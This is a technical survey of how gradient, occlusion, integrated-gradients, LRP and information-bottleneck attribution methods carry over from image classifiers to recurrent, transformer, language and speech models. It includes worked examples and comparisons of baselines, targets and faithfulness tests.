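# Adapting Saliency and Information-Bottleneck Methods from Image Networks to Recurrent, Language and Speech Models

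## Saliency and information-bottleneck methods on image networks

Saliency methods score how much each part of an input contributed to a neural network's output. When a network labels a photograph "dog", for example, a saliency method gives each pixel a score, called an attribution, for its contribution to that label. The attributions for a whole input, laid out over its pixels, its words or the frequencies of a sound recording, form a saliency map. Information-bottleneck methods also produce saliency maps, but they do so by adding noise inside the network and measuring how much information must get through the noise to preserve the output.

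Developers use the maps to check whether a network gets its answers for sensible reasons. For instance, in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) traced a question classifier's decisions back to single words and found that the name "charles" pushed it towards the category of yes/no questions. Most of the methods were developed between 2013 and 2020 on networks that classify images, and several of their assumptions from that setting don't hold for networks that process text or speech.

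### Scoring the pixels of one classifier

A convolutional network slides small filters across an image and records, at each position, how strongly the patch underneath matches each filter. Filters in the first layer respond to oriented edges and opposed colours, and later layers combine these into corners, curves and more complete shapes, as Shahroudnejad (2021) describes in *A Survey on Understanding, Visualizations, and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks*. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) trained a typical network on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Its input is a crop of 224 by 224 pixels in three colour planes, or 150,528 numbers. Its convolutional layers end in a 6 by 6 grid with 256 features at each position. Fully connected layers, in which every unit receives every value from the layer below, turn that grid into one score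 per class, and a softmax converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one.

Write $x$ for the image, $x_i$ for one of its input values and $S_c(x)$ for the score of class $c$ before the softmax. (The probability after the softmax is a less clean target, because it can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall.) Gradient saliency is the size of the derivative:

$$R_i = \left|\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

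Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, justified using derivatives to measure pixel importance by analogy with a linear model, where a pixel's weight measures its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near a given image, and the derivatives are the weights of that function. They took the largest absolute derivative across the three colour channels at each pixel, which required only one backward pass through the network. Because the map uses absolute values, it doesn't distinguish evidence for "dog" from evidence against it.

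Gradient × input keeps the sign and multiplies the derivative by the value of the input:

$$R_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, describe gradient × input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. Multiplying by the input changes the meaning of the score, as Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) show with a toy example in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. A linear model forecasts a person's capital from two investments, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra unit in the second investment raises the forecast far more. But for somebody who put 1,000 into the first and 10 into the second, gradient × input gives 1,050 and 100, so the first investment accounts for most of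 the money. Both scores are correct but measure different things, and Ancona and colleagues call the gradient a local attribution and the product a global one.

Both formulas fail where the network's response has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-variable case, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU is the function that keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. The output climbs from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and stays there. At $x=2$ the derivative is zero, so gradient saliency and gradient × input both give the only input an attribution of zero, although it produced the whole output. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the derivative along a straight path from a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for "no information", to the actual input:

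$$R_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the toy case with a baseline of 0, the derivative is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. Its average is one half and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 1, which equals the change in output. In general, the attributions add up to $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$, a property called completeness. A computer approximates the integral with a sum, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of this difference.

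Occlusion dispenses with derivatives altogether. It replaces a patch $P$ of the image with a blank value and records the drop:

$$R_P = S_c(x) - S_c(x_{P \leftarrow \text{blank}})$$

Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over their test images and plotted the probability of the correct class for each position. On a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face made the probability of "Pomeranian" fall sharply, and the top label became "tennis ball". This method, called occlusion, is easy to interpret because each score is a measured change in output. It is also slow because each patch needs its own forward pass. Ancona and colleagues show that patch size alters the map. In their example, only large patches put the emphasis on the main subject.

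On a linear model, gradient × input, integrated gradients from a zero baseline, and occlusion with zeros all give each input the same score, its weight times its value. They differ only because real networks are nonlinear, and the sequence models below add kinds of nonlinearity that a plain image classifier lacks.

### Using the hidden layers

Pixel-level gradient maps tend to be noisy. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) instead uses the last convolutional layer, where each feature has a small map of where it occurs in the image. The method averages the gradient of the class score over each feature's map to get one weight per feature, then adds up the weighted maps and keeps only the positive part. The result is coarse (14 by 14 cells for the widely used VGG network), so the user enlarges it to the size of the photograph. Grad-CAM locates objects somewhat better than gradient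 saliency. When Selvaraju and colleagues drew boxes from the maps on VGG-16, the box for the top label was wrong in 56.5% of cases with Grad-CAM and 61.1% with gradient saliency. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still teaches Grad-CAM in these steps.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score backwards through the network. Each unit divides the share it receives among the units that fed it, roughly in proportion to what each supplied, until the whole score is distributed over the pixels. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) require conservation, meaning that the total stays the same from layer to layer, so the attributions add up to the score they explain. Positive shares count as evidence for the class and negative shares as evidence against it.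 Bach and colleagues note that conservation alone does not determine the shares, because many sharing rules satisfy it, including some meaningless ones. *What is relevant in a text document?* applied the same scheme to text classifiers, including a convolutional one, but the rules for recurrent networks needed more work.

The information bottleneck predates its use on image networks. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, proposed a way to compress a signal when only some of its information matters. A second variable defines what matters, and the method looks for the shortest code for the signal that still predicts that variable. Speech was one of their examples. A transcript contains orders of magnitude less information than the sound wave, so anyone who cares only about the words can discard nearly all of the recording. A single parameter sets the trade-off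 between compression and prediction, and no setting is uniquely correct. The code can't contain more information about the second variable than the signal does. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review of information theory in machine learning, derives this limit from the data processing inequality.

Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, turned the idea into an attribution method, Information Bottleneck Attribution (IBA). They insert noise into one hidden layer of a trained image network without changing its weights. A bottleneck mask of numbers between 0 and 1 sets how much of each feature passes and how much the noise replaces. An optimiser then searches for the mask that lets through as little information as possible while the network still predicts the right class. The attribution is the information that must pass, measured in bits. On a picture of monkeys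 in a tree, the faces received up to 3 bits per pixel and the tree almost none.

IBA scores each region in bits, which are easier to interpret than a gradient. A score of zero bits guarantees that the network can predict the class without that region, whereas a gradient of 0.02 means little by itself. However, the network might still use the region when no noise is added. In Schulz and colleagues' own comparison with ten other methods on two image networks, IBA did best in five of six settings.

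### What images supply

These methods work as well as they do on image classifiers because the hidden positions match regions of the input, the inputs are continuous, a blank image is a usable baseline, the inputs have a fixed size, and the classifier gives one output per input.

Grad-CAM and IBA depend most heavily on hidden positions matching regions of the image. Each computes scores on a grid inside the network and enlarges the grid to the size of the image, which makes sense only if the top left cell of the grid still corresponds to the top left of the image. Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer for Grad-CAM because the fully connected layers after it lose the spatial arrangement.

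Continuous pixel values suit methods that use derivatives. A pixel can become slightly brighter, so the derivative describes a change that could happen. The path from a black image to a photograph also passes through darker copies of the photograph, which are at least recognisable images.

The blank baseline is the weakest of the five even here. A black image is a valid input that shows no object, and most classifiers give it a score near zero. But *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) points out that a black image is a statistical outlier for most trained networks. A black baseline also hides dark objects, because where a pixel equals the baseline, the factor $x_i - x_i'$ is zero and so is the attribution, whatever the network does with the pixel. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*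 (2019) shows this on an ImageNet classifier. Many image pipelines also subtract the average training image first, as Zeiler and Fergus did, so an input of zeros represents that average image, a greyish blur, instead of a black one.

Because the input images have a fixed size, every mask and map has the same shape, so a researcher can average maps across images or estimate the typical value of each hidden feature at each position. The network also gives one output per input, so the obvious quantity to explain is usually the score of the label it chose.

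### Text

A language model receives tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Its first layer replaces each token with an embedding, a learned vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and all later computation works on vectors. The model's output therefore has derivatives with respect to the embeddings, but the tokens themselves are discrete. No token lies a hundredth of the way from "good" to "bad", so a token can only be replaced by another token. The path that integrated gradients follows passes through vectors that correspond to no text.

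The baseline fails for a similar reason. Sundararajan and colleagues used an embedding of zeros and conceded that it is not a valid input to a text network. They argued that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a zero vector can stand for a word with no importance. Their argument was based on the models of 2017, and anyone who applies it to another model should check the lengths of that model's embeddings.

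Texts also vary in length, and many language models produce a sequence. A sentiment classifier still gives each review one label, but a translator or chatbot generates one token after another. Each generated token has its own probabilities and is a possible target for attribution. A 200-token reply to a 500-token prompt has 100,000 pairs of output and input tokens.

Whether hidden positions match input positions depends on the architecture. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and carries what it has read so far in a vector, the hidden state. The most widely used kind is the LSTM, short for long short-term memory, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997. In its now standard form, with $x_t$ as the embedding at step $t$ and $h_{t-1}$ as the previous hidden state, it computes

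$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i)$$
$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$$
$$o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o)$$
$$g_t = \tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_{t-1} + b_g)$$
$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$$
and then, from the new cell state $c_t$, the next hidden state:

$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The cell state $c_t$ is a vector that holds the long-term memory. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old memory to keep, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new candidate $g_t$ to add, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the memory appears in the hidden state.

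The state $h_t$ may contain information from every token up to step $t$. A noise mask on it therefore removes an unknown mixture of the text, whereas the same mask on a convolutional grid would remove a patch of the image. In gated networks, almost no gradient flows through a nearly saturated gate, even though the gate may determine whether a word enters the memory at all. The slope of $\sigma$ is $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, so a gate at 0.99 has a slope of about 0.01. Shrikumar and colleagues had already noted this problem in 2016. The gates also multiply two quantities that both depend on the input, and it is not obvious how to divide the credit for the product.

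The transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, keeps one vector per token in every layer and lets the vectors exchange information through attention. For position $i$ an attention head computes

$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad z_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$$

where the query $q_i$, the key $k_j$ and the value $v_j$ are linear functions of the vectors at positions $i$ and $j$, and $d$ is the length of the keys. The model adds $z_i$, after one more linear map, to the vector at position $i$, and a small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. In models that generate text, position $i$ receives information only from itself and earlier positions. There is still a vector for each token, so the match with the input looks intact. But a single layer can move information across the entire text, and after a few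 dozen layers the vector above the word "bank" may consist largely of material from elsewhere.

State-space models, of which Mamba is the best known, return to reading step by step but simplify the update:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

Older state-space models keep the matrices $A_t$ and $B_t$ the same at every step, while Mamba computes them from the current input. Because the update is linear in the state, the contribution of an earlier input $x_s$ to $h_t$ can be written explicitly as $A_t A_{t-1} \cdots A_{s+1} B_s x_s$, which is not possible for an LSTM. The state still mixes all past inputs, as an LSTM's does, and Mamba's matrices depend on the text, so the contribution again involves products of input-dependent terms.

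### Speech

Speech recognisers usually take a spectrogram as input. Software cuts the recording into short overlapping windows, commonly about 25 milliseconds long and starting 10 milliseconds apart, and computes the energy in each frequency band within each window. This produces a grid with time along one axis and frequency along the other. Ten seconds of speech in 80 bands fill about 80,000 cells.

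A spectrogram looks like an image and its values are continuous, but the other conditions hold less well. Silence would be the natural blank input, but silence also marks where words and sentences end. If the software has normalised the spectrogram to an average of zero, a grid of zeros represents average loudness, not silence. Recordings differ in length, and the output is a sequence of characters or tokens, often with no record of which moment of sound produced which letter. Recognisers built from LSTM or transformer layers also mix information across positions. Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen (2019) observe in *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* that people readily understand a highlighted phrase or piece of a photograph, whereas a spectrogram can be hard to interpret even for experts. Errors in a saliency map may therefore be harder to notice for speech than for photographs.

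### Faithfulness and the deletion test

Looking right is a poor standard for judging an attribution map. Schulz and colleagues imagine a map that highlights the rails in a picture of a locomotive. A viewer can't tell by looking whether the map is wrong or the network really recognises trains by their tracks. Faithfulness is the degree to which an attribution reflects what the model computes, rather than what seems plausible to people.

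The deletion test is the usual way to measure a map's faithfulness. The tester ranks the parts of the input by attribution, highest first, replaces the top $k$ with a blank value or noise to get an altered input $x^{(k)}$, and plots the score $S_c(x^{(k)})$ as $k$ grows. If the map is faithful, the score should drop early and steeply, or at least faster than when the tester removes parts in random order. Many papers reduce the curve to one number, such as the area under it. Schulz and colleagues describe this kind of degradation as the most common benchmark in the field. Its known weakness is that the altered input may resemble nothing in the training data, which can lower the score even if the removed parts were unimportant.

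### The order of work

Applying these methods takes the same steps on any network: choose the target, choose a method, compute the scores, and test them. A translation example from Sundararajan and colleagues shows these steps on a sequence model. Their LSTM-based system translated "good morning ladies and gentlemen" into "Guten Morgen Damen und Herren". They used the probability of one output token at a time as the target and scored each English token. For the baseline, they set every embedding to zero except those of the start and end markers.

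The choice of method depends partly on how much computation each one takes. Gradient saliency takes one backward pass, occlusion takes one forward pass per patch or word, and IBA, with the settings of Schulz and colleagues, runs the network on 100 noisy copies of the input. LRP takes little computation but needs a sharing rule for every operation in the network, including the gates. For integrated gradients, 20 to 300 steps are usually enough, but Sundararajan and colleagues needed 100 to 1,000 for a translation model because it was so nonlinear. By completeness, the attributions should add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the input and the baseline. If they do not, the sum needs more steps.

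The map linked "Morgen" mostly to "morning" and "und" mostly to "and", which the three researchers judged to be intuitive, and their judgment is evidence that the map is plausible. A deletion test would first blank out "morning" and measure how far the probability of "Morgen" fell, then do the same with another word and compare the two drops.

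## Choosing the output, the input unit and the baseline

An image classifier usually has one label to explain, the pixels are the input, and a black image is a passable baseline. With a language model, the user has to choose the output, the input unit and the baseline, and different choices can give quite different maps for the same prediction.

### One token instead of another

For a text classifier, the output to explain is the class score, as with images. In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) applied gradient saliency from vision to sentiment classifiers, and then to an LSTM that had to repeat an input sentence, drawing one map per output token. When the LSTM produced "hate", the map highlighted "hate" in the input. But the input's influence faded as the output grew, and when the model reached "boring", its own previous words "plot" and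 "is" had more influence than the "boring" it had to copy. Because a generated token depends on the earlier output as well as the prompt, both need scores.

A single token is still an awkward target, because the model picks it from tens of thousands of candidates for several reasons at once. Take the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, found that gradient × input usually gives the highest score to the last word before the prediction, here "from". That word does matter, since it calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but it can't explain why the model preferred "barking" to "crying". Their remedy is to explain the difference between the target token $y_t$ and a second token $y_f$, the foil. If $x_i$ now stands for the whole embedding of token $i$, and $q(y \mid x)$ for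 the model's score for token $y$ before the softmax, contrastive gradient × input is

$$R_i = x_i \cdot \nabla_{x_i}\big(q(y_t \mid x) - q(y_f \mid x)\big)$$

The method credits "dog" when the foil is "crying" and "stop" when the foil is "walking". Subtracting the foil's score from the target's gives $\log(p_t/p_f)$, the log of the ratio of their probabilities, so anything that raises both scores equally cancels out. The same subtraction works for gradient norms and occlusion, and for a speech recogniser's choice between two candidate tokens.

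Yin and Neubig tested this on BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs that differ in one word, where only one sentence is grammatical, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and "Many teenagers were helping herself". They used simple rules to find the word that determines which sentence is grammatical ("teenagers"), and the score was the average of one over that word's rank in the map, so 1 is perfect. On gender agreement with GPT-2, contrast raised the gradient norm's score from 0.478 to 0.809 and occlusion's from 0.764 to 0.964. Random rankings scored 0.718 on these short sentences, so the gradient norm without contrast did worse than chance.

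Contrast doesn't always help. Where a noun had to agree with the "this" or "those" directly before it, contrast lowered the score of gradient × input on GPT-2 from 0.983 to 0.603. The plain method probably scored so well because it favours the last word, which was the right answer in this case. For most of the methods, the gain from contrast was larger when the deciding word was further away.

The benefit to people was small. Ten graduate students made 4,000 guesses about which of two words GPT-2 had given the higher probability. They were right 61.4% of the time with no map, 64.0% with gradient × input and 65.6% with its contrastive version. Across gradient × input and occlusion together, the contrastive versions raised accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

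The map also depends on the choice of foil. When a translation model renders "your dog" into French with the formal "votre", the map without a foil highlights only English words. With the informal "ton" as the foil, the map also highlights the formal "Vous" and "pouvez" earlier in the translation. So the foil should differ from the target only in the respect under study. In *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, Ding and Koehn (2021) isolated a single respect in another way. They replaced the model's last layer with a small one fine-tuned to predict only, say, whether the next verb is singular or plural, and explained that prediction.

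The target can also be the whole predicted distribution, or how spread out that distribution is. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) measured each token's influence on these targets. Methods using them outperformed established gradient methods in 10 of 12 settings across six language models and two datasets. These targets need no foil, but the map again mixes all the reasons for the prediction.

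### Whole answers

For a whole answer $y_1, \dots, y_L$ the natural target is the log-probability of the full sequence,

$$F(x; y) = \sum_{t=1}^{L} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) uses this sum and leaves punctuation and formatting tokens out of the map to reduce noise. For gradient × input, the map of the sum equals the sum of the individual tokens' maps. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) call this kind of addition "row attribution" and argue that it fails on models that write out their reasoning before answering.

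Suppose a prompt mentions 12 boxes of 4 pens, and the model writes "12 × 4 = 48" followed by "The answer is 48". The last "48" is largely copied from the model's own working, so a map of that token over the prompt may show almost nothing. Summing over the whole response makes the 12 and the 4 show up again, but it also gives equal weight to whatever produced "The answer is".

Walker and Ewetz instead trace the influence back through the earlier output. Their method, CAGE, first scores every earlier token, prompt and output alike, for each generated token. It sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by their total, so that each generated token has incoming weights that add up to 1. With these weights in a matrix $A$, the total influence is

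$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

where $A$ holds the direct influence, $A^2$ the influence through one intermediate token, and so on. The series ends because influence only runs forward in the text. Say the answer token draws 0.8 of its weight from an intermediate result and 0.2 from prompt word B, and the intermediate result draws 0.9 from prompt word A and 0.1 from B. Then A receives 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and B receives 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. Row attribution for the answer token would give A nothing.

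On Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, Walker and Ewetz report average improvements of up to 40% over row attribution, and 134% in the best case. However, CAGE discards all evidence against a token, which they say would make the sums unstable if kept. The normalisation also gives a comma that barely depended on other tokens the same total as a word that depended heavily on them.

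Some methods stop tracing credit after a few steps. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) criticises one of them, FlashTrace, for leaving too much credit on the intermediate reasoning and too little on the source of that reasoning. It instead sums credit over all paths, in models that read both images and text.

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, keep the plain sequence log-probability and change how the credit travels back through the network. They run the model twice on the same response, once with the real prompt and once with an end-of-sequence token in place of every prompt token under study. The task is then to divide the drop in $F$ among those tokens. Ordinary derivatives can't do this exactly, because the two runs are far apart. DeltaTrace replaces the derivative of each activation function with the slope between its two observed points,

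$$\frac{h_1 - h_0}{a_1 - a_0}$$

where $a$ is the input to the function, $h$ its output, and the subscripts mark the masked run (0) and the real run (1). In the earlier toy case, where the output climbs from 0 to 1 and then levels off, the slope between $x=0$ and $x=2$ is one half, and multiplying by the distance of 2 recovers the full change of 1. Where an operation multiplies two quantities that both changed, as attention does, each gets half of the part that depends on both. The signed scores add up to the measured drop, so a user can sum them over a name or a paragraph.

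Liang and colleagues compared DeltaTrace with six other methods on 13 retrieval and reasoning tasks with Qwen3-8B. In a deletion test, DeltaTrace had the best average on 10 tasks, with its largest gain over FlashTrace on mathematics problems. FlashTrace scored best on the other three, in which the model had to look up several keys at once. The deletion test replaces tokens with the same end-of-sequence token that DeltaTrace uses as its baseline, so it measures nearly the same quantity that DeltaTrace divides up. A separate test avoids this overlap by measuring how much of the known evidence each method ranked near the top. DeltaTrace led on all ten tasks with planted evidence, but AttnLRP was slightly ahead on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts (87.5% against 85.4%).

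### From embedding dimensions to words

A derivative with respect to an embedding has one entry per dimension, but most users want one number per word. Li and colleagues averaged the absolute values of these entries. Taking the norm of the gradient is similar. The main alternative is the dot product of the gradient with the embedding, which is gradient × input summed over the dimensions.

The two can disagree completely. Take three-dimensional embeddings and two words from a film review:

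| Word | Embedding | Gradient | Sum of absolute gradients | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | (1, 1, 0.5) | (3, −3, 1) | 7 | 3 − 3 + 0.5 = 0.5 |
| "great" | (2, 1, 2) | (1, 1, 0.5) | 2.5 | 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 |

"The" is nearly three times as important as "great" by the norm, but "great" is eight times as important as "the" by the dot product. The norm measures how far the output could move if the embedding shifted in the worst possible direction, which may not lead to any actual word. The dot product estimates how the output would change if the embedding were set to zero. It is small for "the" because the contributions of the first two dimensions cancel. Unlike the norm, the dot product can also be negative. If the embedding of "the" were (−1, 1, 0.5), the dot product would be −5.5 and the norm would still be 7.

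Ding and Koehn used the dot product after finding in preliminary tests that the norm did much worse. Yin and Neubig's results are more mixed. On GPT-2, the dot product was far better for agreement between a noun and the word before it (0.983 against 0.598), but the norm was far better at finding the verb that requires a living subject (0.699 against 0.233). The dot product is a sensible default, mainly because its scores have a sign and can be added up, though it assumes that a zero embedding means "no word".

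One word may be split into several tokens, so it matters that their scores are added up. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (Enguehard, 2023) shows maps of the sentence "this is junk food cinema at its greasiest" in which one method highlights the token "gr" and another highlights "ea". The highlighted tokens differ, but a reader would say that both methods picked "greasiest". Signed scores can be summed over a word's tokens, but summing norms favours words that the tokeniser splits into many tokens.

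For long reasoning texts, even words are too small a unit. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, argue for using sentences instead, and find that a few sentences, typically ones that plan or backtrack, have an outsized effect on what follows. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) also uses sentences, for models whose gradients the user can't access. Summing attributions over a sentence can hide opposing effects, since +3 and −3 add up to zero. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) therefore reports both the strength of the attributions in each segment and how consistently they share the same sign.

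### Baselines and the path from them

No embedding clearly stands for "no information". An embedding of zeros is a point in the space like any other, and some words may lie close to it. Enguehard points out that training doesn't shape the embedding of the padding token, which fills short texts up to a fixed length, so it could be close to one word and far from another. He prefers the mask token, which replaces randomly chosen words during the training of models such as BERT. But BERT learns to fill in the mask from context, so the mask isn't neutral either. For models without a mask token, such as GPT-2, he uses padding instead. The end-of-sequence token in DeltaTrace also has a meaning, since it marks the end of the text.

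The points between the baseline and the input are a problem too. They match no word, so the model never trained on them, and its gradients there may mean little. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, measured the problem as the average distance from points on the path to the nearest real word. Their alternative, DIG, bends the path so that it passes close to words:

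1. Start at the input word and list its nearest neighbours in the vocabulary.
2. Choose one neighbour as the anchor. One version takes the neighbour that needs the smallest correction in step 3, and the other takes the one with the most dimensions already between the current word and the baseline.
3. Correct the anchor. Keep each dimension whose value lies between those of the current word and the baseline, and replace every other dimension with a value slightly closer to the baseline than the current word's. With a word at (4, 2), a baseline at (0, 0), an anchor at (3, 5) and ten steps, the 3 stays and the 5 becomes 1.8.
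4. Use the corrected point as the next stop on the path, and repeat from the anchor.
5. At each stop multiply the gradient by the distance to the next stop, and add up the products.

Sanyal and Ren tested DIG with a padding baseline on three BERT-family models and three sets of film reviews. They report that it beat integrated gradients and three other gradient methods in eight of the nine combinations. For DistilBERT on SST2, which contains single sentences, the average distance to the nearest word fell from 0.344 to 0.229. Removing the 20% of words DIG ranked highest lowered the probability of the predicted class by 0.310, compared with 0.248 for integrated gradients. Human judges also preferred DIG's maps.

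The careful search for anchors seems to matter less than the formula suggests. When Sanyal and Ren picked anchors at random from the whole vocabulary, DIG kept about nine tenths of its improvement over integrated gradients for DistilBERT on IMDB, a set of longer reviews. Unlike in integrated gradients, adding steps in DIG makes the path longer instead of finer, so the sum of the attributions drifts away from the total it should equal. The user has to insert midpoints between the stops to correct this.

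Enguehard had a different objection to the straight path. Integrated gradients moves all the words at once, so halfway along, the whole sentence consists of half-words and may mean something else entirely. His method, SIG, handles one word at a time. It replaces word $i$ with the mask token and leaves the rest of the sentence alone, which gives a separate baseline $\bar{x}^{\,i}$ for each word. It then integrates the gradient along the straight line from $\bar{x}^{\,i}$ to $x$, sums over the embedding dimensions, and finally rescales the scores across the sentence. Before the rescaling, the score of word $i$ is

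$$R_i = \sum_j (x_{ij} - \bar{x}^{\,i}_{ij}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(\bar{x}^{\,i} + \alpha(x - \bar{x}^{\,i})\big)}{\partial x_{ij}}\, d\alpha = F(x) - F(\bar{x}^{\,i})$$

where $j$ runs over the dimensions. Enguehard gives the second equality as a form of completeness. Its right-hand side is the occlusion score from image networks, with a mask token in place of the grey square. So if the integral is accurate, SIG ranks words exactly as occlusion does, and occlusion needs only one forward pass per word. SIG took about five days for 2,000 IMDB reviews with BERT on one graphics card. Enguehard did not include occlusion in his comparison, and anyone who wants only word scores should try it first.

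Scoring one word at a time is known to undervalue words with overlapping meanings. In "a superb, wonderful film", masking either adjective may barely change the model's output because the other still conveys the sentiment, so both get low scores. For the same reason, SIG's scores don't add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the full sentence and a fully masked one.

### When the ranking reverses

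Enguehard ran the comparison with both baselines, and the best-scoring method differed between them. The SST2 scores below measure how much the predicted class's probability falls after removing the top 20% of words, so higher is better.

| Method | DistilBERT, padding | DistilBERT, mask | RoBERTa, padding | RoBERTa, mask | BERT, padding | BERT, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.251 | 0.445 | 0.227 | 0.405 | 0.235 | 0.345 |
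| DIG | 0.310 | 0.384 | 0.249 | 0.263 | 0.292 | 0.287 |
| SIG | 0.466 | 0.473 | 0.398 | 0.440 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

DIG beats integrated gradients in all nine combinations of model and dataset when the baseline is padding, but loses in all nine when it is the mask. Sanyal and Ren's result was real, but it depended on a baseline that suited integrated gradients badly. Enguehard concludes that staying close to real words matters less than Sanyal and Ren thought. SIG hardly changes between the two baselines, perhaps because the rest of the sentence stays intact.

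The test can depend on the baseline too. Gradient × input uses no baseline, so its results should be the same in both sets of runs. On BERT with SST2, they are the same when the test deletes the words. But its score changes from −0.454 to −0.263 on a second measure, which replaces the words with a token and takes the log of the change in probability. The replacement token most likely changed along with the baseline. A test that replaces words with the baseline token can favour maps made with that token, so it is safer to delete the words or to try a second token.

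Two quick checks catch most bad baselines. The first is to run the model on the baseline alone. If a sentiment classifier gives a row of padding tokens a 90% probability of being a negative review, the attributions measure the change from a strongly negative prediction, and ordinary words may get positive scores just for not being padding. The second is to recompute the map with another baseline and compare the few highest-scoring words. If they change, the map reflects the choice of baseline at least as much as the model.

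## Gradient saliency through recurrent steps

In a recurrent network, an input's gradient depends on how many steps separate it from the output, and no choice of target or baseline changes that. In an LSTM, the gradient can shrink at every step, so inputs near the start may get scores close to zero. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues called this vanishing saliency in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019). So when part of a saliency map is blank, the network may have ignored those inputs, or it may have used them and the gradient shrank during backpropagation.

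### The route through the forget gates

Suppose an LSTM reads $T$ inputs and computes a class score $S$ from its last hidden state $h_T$. An early input $x_s$ changes the cell state $c_s$, which carries the change forward. The input also changes the hidden state $h_s$, which feeds into the gates at the next step and so affects every later step.

The cell-state route is easy to calculate. Because $c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$, a small change in $c_{t-1}$ reaches $c_t$ multiplied by the forget gate $f_t$. Along this route alone, the gradient at step $s$ is

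$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial c_s} = \frac{\partial S}{\partial h_T} \odot o_T \odot \big(1-\tanh^2(c_T)\big) \odot f_T \odot f_{T-1} \odot \cdots \odot f_{s+1}$$

Multiplying by the derivative of $c_s$ with respect to $x_s$ gives the gradient for the input itself. Only the product of forget gates depends on the distance. If the gate had the same value at every step, the product would be:

| Forget gate | Left after 10 steps | Left after 100 steps | Steps until half is left |
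|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 69 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.006 | 14 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.00003 | 7 |

One hundred steps cover a paragraph of text at one token per step, but only one second of speech at 10 milliseconds per step. Real gates vary from step to step, and each entry of the cell state has its own gate, so the entries that decay most slowly carry most of the gradient over long distances. If one entry has a gate of 0.99 and the rest have 0.90, almost all the gradient that survives 100 steps comes through that entry.

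Fading along this route is often correct. Starting from an empty memory, the final cell state is

$$c_T = \sum_{s=1}^{T} \big(f_T \odot \cdots \odot f_{s+1}\big) \odot i_s \odot g_s$$

so the same product that shrinks the gradient also shrinks what the network wrote into memory at step $s$. If the gates have reduced that content to 0.00003 of its original size and nothing has refreshed it, the network has practically forgotten the input, and a blank map is right.

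The gradient through the hidden state is harder to predict. Ismail and colleagues omit it, arguing that repeated multiplication by the recurrent weight matrix makes it vanish if the matrix's largest eigenvalue is below 1, but a trained network may not meet that condition. *h-detach* (2018), a method for training LSTMs, splits the gradient in the same way and is based on the premise that the hidden-state part can grow large enough to outweigh the cell-state part. An early input may then get a large, erratic score instead of a small one.

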